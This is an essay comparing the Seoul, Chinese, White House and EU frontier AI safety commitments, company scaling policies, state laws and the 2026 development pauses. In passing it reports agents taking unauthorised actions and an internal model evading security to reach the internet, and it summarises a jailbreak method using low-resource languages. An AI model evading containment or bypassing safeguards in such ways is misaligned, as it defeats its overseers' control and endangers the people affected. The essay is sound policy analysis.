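The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, which is a slightly odd order. An auditor hired in December will at first be able to check the company only against its own rules.

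The dates also apply only to preparations. A company could meet all of them without completing an audit, let alone publishing one, and by the end of December it needs only a timetable for the technical controls that monitor its models. Still, a deadline makes failure easier to see and question, for example if Meta has no external auditor on 1 January.

The deadlines also give some reason to doubt AI Central's complaint that every signatory already operated all four layers. If they all did, none would have needed a deadline for forming a team or hiring an auditor. The companies may have had teams that didn't quite match the accord's description. Their announcements at the end of December should help settle this, because a company that names its first external auditor can't have had one before.

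The White House may return to the subject soon afterwards. On 4 October Trump gave his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring. The report is therefore due around 1 February 2027, the day after the second deadline.

### Testing before release

The voluntary testing regime that Trump ordered in June 2026 takes a different approach. Crowell & Moring think it was a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models. Graylin and Paul Triolo say that Anthropic's Mythos model had by then intensified the American debate over how to control model releases.

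Under the June order, government testers examine the model itself, while under the September accord a private auditor examines the company's controls. The quality of those controls doesn't determine whether the model is dangerous. In principle the two arrangements would work well together, though Crowell & Moring read the accord as a move away from government scrutiny and towards self-policing.

National commitments have their clearest advantage in testing of this kind. A government knows classified details about weapons that it would never give to a company, and certainly not to a foreign government, so it can test whether a model can provide them. It can also tell the developer about a problem privately.

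The drawback is that outsiders can't judge whether the regime works while its framework stays confidential. A developer is also free to refuse.

China has the technical means to do something similar but perhaps not the authority. Triolo describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as possibly the most capable Chinese institution for testing frontier models, but he found little public evidence that it can demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Tencent. The laboratory also trains its own models, so those companies might not want a competitor examining theirs.

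### The texts compared

The table sets the Chinese and American texts beside the Seoul commitments.

| Clause | Seoul, 2024 | China, 2024 and 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Each company defines the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | "Realistic" baselines, with nothing about what happens if a model crosses one | None |
| Duty not to deploy | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | None | None, though companies must fix problems that they find |
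| Red-teaming | Internal and external, as an existing good practice | By specialists, before each release or update | No mention, but companies must monitor capabilities |
| Open-weight models | No separate clause | "Appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases | No separate clause |
| Outside audit | Companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | None, though CAICT plans testing to support the 2025 framework | An independent auditor or evaluator |
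| Disclosure | A public safety framework and reports on progress, with exceptions for sensitive details | Safety measures, model capabilities, limits and risks | No promise to publish audit results |

None of the three texts is the strictest on every point. Only the Seoul signatories promised to hold back a model that is too dangerous. The Chinese text is the only one with a clause about open-source releases, which makes sense given how many of its signatories publish their models. Only the accord requires a company to let an outsider check its controls. A company that kept all three would have a fairly good safety programme, but no company has signed all three.

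### One dangerous model under three texts

Suppose a company has trained a near-frontier model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and wants to publish the weights next month.

Under the Seoul commitments, the company must assess the model before releasing it and compare the remaining risk with its own threshold. The risk is much harder to keep below the threshold for an open-weight model, because the usual safeguards stop working once the weights are public. Anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the company can't see who is using it. Only changes to the model itself, such as training it again without the relevant biology papers, would reduce the risk much, and a determined user might undo even those. If nothing brings the risk below the threshold, the company has promised not to publish the weights, though it may still be able to offer the model through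 its own closely monitored service.

But the company chose the threshold. It could have set the limit at help that makes a mass-casualty attack likely, and then decided its model falls just short. It could also argue that a rival's model already gives the same help, so publishing its own would add little risk.

Under the 2024 Chinese text, the company's safety team must assess the model before release, and its specialists must test it with simulated attacks. But the testing clause doesn't mention biological weapons. It does list healthcare, and a model that knows a lot about viruses might do very well on tests in that field. The company must also take "appropriate" measures for an open-source release and tell the public about potential risks. It could plausibly meet these promises by training the model to refuse harmful requests, adding a warning to the documentation and publishing the weights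 on schedule.

The 2025 framework would make it harder to defend publishing a guide to making viruses, because a company that follows it promises to prevent misuse in high-risk settings. But the framework has no test for deciding when a risk is too high, so the company could argue that its warning and its refusals were enough prevention.

Under the White House accord, the company must monitor the model for biological risks during training, so it should discover the dangerous ability early. Its internal team and its auditor then check that the monitoring worked, and the board committee hears about it. Even if all of this works, the company could still publish the weights. The auditor assesses whether the controls operated as intended, and they did, because they detected the dangerous ability. The directors may well stop the release, but they have not promised to. Once other people are running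 copies, the company also cannot keep its promise to monitor deployment.

Under the June order, an American company could also choose to show the model to the government before release. That might be the most useful thing it could do.

The outcome therefore depends on which company trained the model. Nvidia publishes open-weight models and has signed the Seoul commitments and the accord, so it has promised to stop at its threshold and to hire an auditor. Zhipu has signed the Seoul and Chinese texts and made the same promise to stop. DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed only the Chinese text and have not made that promise. Moonshot has promised nothing under any of the three texts.

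### Convergence or missing thresholds?

Singer interprets the similar wording of the Chinese and Seoul texts as a sign of convergence. In this view, the Chinese text's domestic label made the promises easier for Beijing to support, and a national commitment reached companies that the Seoul summit had not.

Sceptics reply that the Chinese text lacks red lines, which they consider the most important part. AI Frontiers accepts that the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments, but says that the 2025 revision put only "marginally more emphasis" on frontier risks and that Chinese leaders still rank safety below economic growth.

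The framework contains no thresholds, although the people behind it knew about them. AI Frontiers reports that the network that later launched the framework called for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks in its founding document in February 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped to present the framework at the July conference, published its own detailed process for managing frontier risks the same week, with test results for Chinese and foreign models. It used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute. The omission looks deliberate, perhaps because the companies or the ministry would not accept thresholds. A more innocent explanation is that limits on biological weapons seemed out of place in a text for 17 companies, including an antivirus firm and a maker of image-recognition software.

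I think Singer is right about procedures, because Chinese and Western companies have agreed to do similar things before a release. That agreement would help if most disasters came from companies that never looked for danger. But I think the sceptics are right about limits, because the companies haven't agreed on what they should do when they find danger.

The same criticism applies to the 2026 White House accord, which has no thresholds, like the Chinese text and unlike the Seoul commitments. This suggests that it is hard to get companies to promise to stop in a domestic agreement, although two texts are a small sample. The omission matters less in the American case because all six of the accord's signatories had already promised thresholds at Seoul, while only three of the 17 Chinese companies have done so.

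Chinese attitudes may also be changing. Triolo writes that *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, has usually referred to public safety and social stability, and much less to weapons or loss of control. He saw signs at the 2026 conference that this was starting to change, and thought Xi's speech there showed that China's safety researchers should be taken seriously. Graylin, however, found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than a research priority of their own.

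Developers that think of safety as compliance probably won't set strict limits just because a foreign summit invited them to, but they might if their own ministry asked. This could help the case for national commitments. The alliance's earlier pledges became the basis of binding rules, so a threshold clause in the next revision of the Chinese commitments could matter more than another signature on the Seoul list.

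### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also been building its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's Shanghai conference opened. Graylin and colleagues report that the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus, Laos, Cuba and Venezuela, but no major Western democracy.

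The organisation's members are governments, and its main purpose is to help developing countries get access to AI. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. No company based in any of the ten founders named above has signed any of the six texts, so for now the organisation does not make the commitments any broader.

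Graylin describes two views of the organisation. One is that China wants to set standards, and make other countries dependent on its technology, before the United Nations can agree on anything binding. The other is that the organisation offers poorer countries roughly the training, data and computing power that the UN itself has proposed for them, so it and the UN could merge some of their work. He thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what the organisation will do, and he recommends that Western governments take part as observers.

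The organisation could still affect safety commitments indirectly. Many of its members are likely to rely on Chinese open-weight models, because these are cheap and anyone can run them. If they also adopt Chinese evaluation methods, an approach to testing that lacks thresholds would spread to countries whose governments had no part in writing it. Governments that use the models could also ask for more than the Chinese text contains, and developers that want their business would have some reason to agree.

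### Connecting national commitments

Supporters of national commitments can still favour connecting different countries' rules. Graylin reports a proposal from the 2026 conference for countries to keep their own rules but agree on how to connect them. They would share definitions of an AI incident, a form for reporting one and a way of deciding which incidents are urgent. They could also use common test suites and recognise each other's results, so that a model tested in Shanghai would not need the same test again in California.

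The model for this was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on signals and procedures to keep their warships from colliding. The two navies did not need to trust each other or share a rulebook. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is a step toward a similar arrangement.

Commitments about releasing dangerous models would be harder to connect. American and Chinese testers could agree that a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and each government could recognise the other's test as sound. But neither the Chinese text nor the White House accord sets a limit to compare the result with, so even if both governments agreed about the danger, neither country's developers would have promised under their national text to withhold the model.

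## The view that promises fail under competition unless law backs them

A developer that has promised to withhold a dangerous model can still change its mind. Five of the six texts set no penalty for doing so, and the sixth, the EU code, has one only because the AI Act also applies. Some people conclude that what happens to a company that breaks its promise matters more than who signs.

Semafor reported in February 2026 that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, highlights a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". This view is convenient for a chief executive because it excuses his company for moving fast in the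 meantime, though the law he is asking for would bind his company too.

### How a delay can lead to a weaker policy

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, finds that it could help people carry out cyberattacks, and holds it back for three months to add safeguards. In April a rival releases a similar model with fewer safeguards. Some of the developer's business customers sign one-year contracts with the rival, so they don't come back when the developer releases its model in June. The rival's growth attracts investors, whose money pays for more chips and researchers, so its next model is ready sooner.

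When the cautious developer next reviews its safety policy, its executives know what the last delay cost. They can loosen the policy without giving up on safety, by deciding that one threshold was too strict or that one test took too long. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether new evidence or lost revenue changed their minds. A company that expects to lose customers may also revise its policy before it has delayed anything.

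The pressure depends on how close the rivals are. Amodei said in November that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The research group Epoch AI had estimated at the start of the year that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag is probably similar for open-weight models, because Chinese developers make the best ones.

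By Amodei's figures, a three-month delay would cost the top American developer a quarter to half of its lead over Chinese developers, and perhaps all of its lead over the next American one. The most immediate pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic therefore comes from companies that have signed most of the same texts. Getting Alibaba and DeepSeek to sign the Seoul commitments would do little to reduce that pressure.

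Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. Thezvi wonders whether some candidates cite a practice mainly to look like a good fit.

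This mechanism probably works better for practices that demand little of a company than for those that demand a lot. A rival might start publishing risk reports to win over a few researchers, but it is less likely to copy a three-month delay. OpenAI quickly matched the promise to admit outside evaluators, but according to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in without giving them all the access that employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

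### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. The company originally said the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as PC Gamer quotes it. Anthropic still promised in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

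It dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. One executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

Anthropic explains its reasoning at more length in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It argues that if one developer paused while others released systems without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

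An appendix lists three situations in which its rivals' position or conduct triggers a commitment:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
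| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and to delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

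The table doesn't cover the case in which a rival is careless and about as advanced as Anthropic. Holding back would hurt Anthropic most in that case, and the company has not promised to do so. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is automating the research. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not count for that reason alone. For that risk, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections, or better ones, whatever its rivals do.

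Anthropic may be getting close to the higher level. According to WPXI, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. That estimate doesn't quite match the policy's test, which covers capabilities more generally and compares progress with a period when AI contributed little to research.

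The change is good evidence for the view, but Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers carry on, "has not yet arisen". The company was therefore responding to a forecast about its rivals. It had also always reserved the right to revise the policy.

The new version has some safeguards. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little risk because rivals' models exist, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must both approve the decision. In that case the company must also publish an analysis of the competition, with some redactions. Not every later revision has loosened the policy. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports. But the July version was the fifth of 2026, and such frequent changes make it hard for outsiders to rely on any particular promise.

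The policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and they made no exception for when rivals are careless. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets companies set their own thresholds and revise their approach if they explain why, and that it did explain. No one has the authority to decide whether that is good enough. People who want law behind the promises may find this the most telling part of the episode, because signing the commitments did not prevent the change or give anyone a way to challenge it.

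### Clauses about rivals in other frameworks

Other companies had written rivals into their policies before Anthropic's change. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions. OpenAI would first:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed
- acknowledge publicly that it is changing its requirements
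- judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Critics objected to the clause when it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and the public acknowledgement is the only one outsiders can easily check. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the rival behaves worse, because if the rival's model already gives dangerous help, a second model that gives the same help may add little risk.

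But every developer can reason this way. Suppose one developer's careless release creates a 2% yearly chance of disaster, and each of four other developers would add 0.2 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. Each could call its own addition small, but together they would raise the risk to 2.8%.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework dealt with the problem more loosely, without conditions like OpenAI's. The company presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless everyone adopted them, and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's framework, published the same month, reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model would be less likely to reach that level if a competitor's could already do the same.

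These clauses are not necessarily cynical. If a protection is useless when only one company adopts it, the public loses nothing when that company drops it. Stating this condition in advance is also more honest than promising to keep the protection regardless and then dropping it. But under these clauses, one developer's decision to take more risk can lead others to lower their standards without breaking their own policies.

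### The pauses of 2026

If competition always won, leading developers would never hold anything back. In 2026 they did so several times:

| Period | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and some higher-risk training | Unauthorised actions by its agents |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Safety and security work, after a model got round its safeguards |
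| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next frontier model | A "higher standard of safety" |

The summer pauses followed three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for several weeks. Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

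*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September pause came after one of its internal models evaded security measures and gained internet access.

Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work and promised to extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei also disclosed that the company had limited internal use of one frontier model pending further testing, and had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse.

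Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic used the delay to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If so, the work seems to have been worth doing, and it is unclear how long the fixes would have waited without the delay.

Investors did not obviously object to the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. But the company had listed only on 19 November, and one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of the delay's cost. Amodei himself wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

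### What caused the pauses?

The companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, after the summer and September pauses had begun, so it can't have caused them. The Seoul commitments were already in place, but neither company appears to have said that it was acting on them. Incidents are a better explanation, because a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems has good reason to stop and find out why, even if it never promised to.

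Legal exposure may have added to this. OpenAI and Anthropic could face claims over systems their agents entered, and California requires large developers to report serious incidents. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and a new incident just before the sale would have been expensive. Companies seldom give reasons like these, and these companies did not.

The November delay came after Anthropic had signed the accord, but nothing in the accord calls for delaying training. Anthropic's own policy may have been a bigger factor. Earlier in November the company said it had activated part of that policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The company may also simply have wanted to be more careful, as Amodei said.

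The November delay is therefore the best counterexample to the view, since Anthropic accepted a real setback when neither a law nor an incident forced it to. But the setback was small compared with what Amodei thinks is necessary. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which he expects to make up for some of the lost time. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while he recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days.

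In June the company had been less willing to act alone. It called for a coordinated slowdown but didn't pause on its own, and it released Claude Fable 5 four days later, according to The Next Web. The company probably kept its place among the leaders despite its six-week delay in November. It might have lost that place with a six-month delay, which no leading developer has tried.

News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind. Amodei now wants legislation to stop companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. This resembles the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, but it would apply to all companies.

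### What the EU code adds

The EU has gone furthest in backing such promises with law. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also document how the model works, though the Act exempts many open-weight models.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties apply whether or not a company has signed the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or recall a model.

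The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. Signatories of the safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, much as under the Seoul commitments, but a regulator can demand to see their reasoning and need not accept it.

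A company that signs knows which documents the Commission expects, and the Commission has confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, on how to apply the code consistently, according to the European Commission. The Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine, but signatories can still be fined.

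A large enough fine can outweigh what a company under competitive pressure would gain by releasing a model early. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion would lose €500 million by delaying a model for six weeks. The maximum fine is €1.5 billion, so the expected cost of releasing early exceeds the loss from delay once the chance of a full fine is more than one in three. If the promise were purely voluntary, the company would weigh the €500 million only against the damage to its reputation.

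### Why some developers refused

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the AI Act required. The second complaint makes some sense, because a company that has to obey the Act anyway may prefer to argue about what it means than to accept the code's more detailed interpretation. But by refusing, Meta gave up the easier way of showing compliance, a disadvantage that companies did not face when they stayed off the Seoul list.

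xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but thought the code's copyright provisions overreached and other parts would harm innovation. It must therefore find another way to show that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, as the Commission's page notes.

No Chinese developer seems to have explained its absence. One likely reason is that the safety chapter may not have applied to many Chinese models. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of the model that made the company famous in early 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. This estimate is based on the model's published size and the amount of text used to train it. Newer models may well exceed the threshold.

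Another possible reason is that signing is worth less to a company that publishes its weights for free and has few paying customers in Europe. A Chinese company may also hesitate to give a foreign regulator details of its models. Sharing those details would have been awkward even for Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe.

### State laws in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties are for those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

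California's law in effect turns a company's own safety promises into legal duties. Its weakness is that the company can rewrite those promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

Anthropic also wrote a separate document for the Californian law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised it for being weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and for having no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. His criticism appears in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

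OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the Californian law and the EU code. In it, OpenAI says that its voluntary policy may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. Separating the two documents gives lawyers a clearer text to enforce, but it also lets a company put its more ambitious promises in the one that is harder to enforce.

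The fines are also small. The developer in the earlier example would save about 500 times California's maximum fine by skipping its delay, so fines would cost it much only if it committed a long series of violations. Bad publicity or a court case might deter it more.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI. Neither California's law nor New York's exempts foreign or government-owned companies, so a developer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi that met the thresholds and offered its models in both states could come under both laws. State ownership would not necessarily protect it, since American law generally denies foreign governments immunity for commercial activity.

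In practice these laws mostly bind American companies, because few others combine that much revenue with that much computing power. The laws may not last in their present form, as Congress has been debating whether a federal law should override state ones. According to Lotz, Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. But Calvin criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, because it would have overridden significant parts of state law.

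Amodei and thezvi both want companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness, but think this is not enough. One reason is that a catastrophe could cost far more than a developer owns. Once a lawsuit would bankrupt the company, the risk of even greater damage gives it no further financial reason to be careful.

### Laws and borders

One objection to this view is that a law applies only within its jurisdiction. If the EU or California makes careful development expensive, customers may turn to developers elsewhere, and the companies that obey the law will lose business just as they would under a voluntary promise.

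The usual reply is that a government can regulate any company that sells in its market. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers that train their models or sell access from outside Europe. Few large developers would want to give up Europe or California, so a strict rule in one big market can change what companies do everywhere.

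But a company can leave the market. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU its models that handle both images and text, because it found the regulatory environment there unpredictable. Withdrawing removes the regulator's main leverage over a company, but an accident in the company's American data centres could still harm Europeans.

Controlling market access also gives governments little influence over models that developers use only internally, the kind Amodei worries about when he writes about AI improving itself. A developer could train a powerful model and use it for months to help develop the next one before selling anything in Europe.

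Open-weight models are the other gap. Alibaba and Tencent have cloud businesses in Europe, so action by the Commission would hurt them much more than it would hurt Moonshot or DeepSeek. The Commission could tell European hosting companies to take down a dangerous model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. The Chinese government is the one best placed to stop a developer like Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing the weights in the first place.

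## Whether wider membership means weaker promises or weaker compliance

A long list of signatories could weaken a commitment in two ways. The organisers might soften the text so that more companies will sign it, or the extra companies might sign a strong text and then fail to keep it. Organisers worried about the first problem should be choosier about whom they try to please while drafting, and those worried about the second should check afterwards whether signatories are complying.

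### Breadth and strictness in the six texts

If wide membership led to softer texts, the texts with signatories from the most countries should promise the least about severe risk.

| Text | Signatories | Home countries | Covers severe risk | Limit on acceptable risk | Promise to hold back a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | 22 | At least 7 | Yes, in one chapter | Set by each company, subject to a regulator | Yes |
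| Seoul | 20 | 6 | Yes | Set by each company | Yes |
| 2023 White House | 16 | 3 | Yes | None | No |
| New Delhi | 11 | 3 | No | None | No |
| China | 17 | 1 | Barely | "Realistic" baselines | No |
| 2026 White House | 6 | 1 | Yes | None | No |

Among these six texts, wider membership goes with stronger promises. Only the two with the widest membership contain a promise to hold back a dangerous model. Six texts with five different hosts can't establish a rule, but they do show that a commitment can have many signatories and still include a promise to stop.

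One reason is that later signatories can rarely change the text. The Seoul wording stayed the same when four more companies joined in February 2025. The experts drafting the EU code finished it before any company signed, so the objections from Meta and xAI reduced the number of signatures but didn't change the text. A company can soften a text only if the drafters want its signature and expect it to object.

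The Seoul organisers may have had such objections in mind when they let each company set its own risk limits. But the much shorter 2026 accord also leaves its controls to the companies, so companies seem unwilling to sign without this discretion, however many are involved.

The EU code also admits small developers without weakening the duties of large ones. Pleias, a small French developer, can sign the whole code, but the safety chapter will apply to it only if it trains a model with systemic risk. The White House commitments of 2023 instead had every company make the same eight promises.

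### The eight promises of 2023

The signatories of the 2023 White House commitments promised to:

- test models by attacking them, with both their own staff and outsiders, for risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and harm to society
- share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with other companies and governments
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff
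- reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities
- develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on their models' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses
- do research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer

None of these commitments specifies when a company should stop. The first seven signatories were very similar, since all were American and trained general-purpose models. Ten months later, 16 organisations from six countries promised more at Seoul.

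The most likely explanation is that the drafters at Seoul had examples to copy, which the White House had lacked. METR introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, two months after the first White House round.

### New Delhi as a test case

The New Delhi commitments look like the clearest case of promises becoming weaker as membership widened. Four Indian developers joined, and neither of the two promises concerns severe risk.

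The first promise, on usage data, is meant to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. The second covers testing across languages and cultures. Signatories can choose their own tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

The first promise requires little new from the biggest signatories. Anthropic had been publishing reports on how people use Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. The second promise probably requires more. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as clear but nonbinding, and credits it to years of research and advocacy.

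Multilingual testing is also relevant to severe risk. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to help with 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. A company might find this problem by testing its model's safeguards in Hindi, but would miss it if it tested only whether the model is useful in Hindi.

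Wider membership seems unlikely to explain the missing safety promises. It would do so only if the four Indian developers had resisted them or the organisers had left them out for their sake. The other seven signatories had already promised at Seoul to set limits. The Indian developers had little reason to object to a similar promise, because they are well behind the frontier and it would hardly have covered their models.

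The host's aims are a better explanation. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, said the initiative put India at the forefront of "building a Global South-led perspective on AI governance", quoted in DT Next's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. His ministry expected usage data to help governments get more of AI's benefits while reducing its risks, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The Carnegie Endowment describes a gradual shift in the summits' focus, from existential risk at Bletchley to practical impact in New Delhi. That shift began before any Indian developer had signed a commitment.

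Membership may still have influenced the text. Sarvam and BharatGen build models for Indian languages, so they benefit when governments and customers pay attention to performance in those languages. But the Indian government also wanted that attention, so the two influences are hard to separate. An early draft would help separate them, but nobody appears to have published one.

The other texts also reflect their hosts' priorities. Britain had built its summit series around severe risks, and the Trump administration preferred self-policing. Whether the next text includes a promise about severe risk probably depends more on which government is hosting than on how many companies it invites.

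### How well the 2023 signatories kept their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed study of compliance. They split the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 cases. They agreed on 363 and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

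| Score | Signed in July 2023 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI | |
| 80% | Anthropic | |
| 77% | Google | |
| 73% | Microsoft | |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta | |
| 53% | | IBM |
| 50% | | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection | Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | | Apple |

(The paper prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its own averages work only if Adobe scored 50%.)

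The mean score was 53%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the lower figure fits its other results. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero out of three, and the top three scored two each. The other two must have scored one each, for a total of eight points out of 48, or 17%.

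Compliance averaged 69.0% among companies that signed in July 2023 and 44.6% among those that signed in September. It averaged 74.4% among members of the Frontier Model Forum and 40.7% among the other companies.

These are almost the same comparison, because the July group was the six companies that belonged to the Forum by the end of 2024, plus Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September average, which suggests that signing early was not what mattered. However, one company that had lost most of its staff is weak evidence.

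### What else could explain the gap

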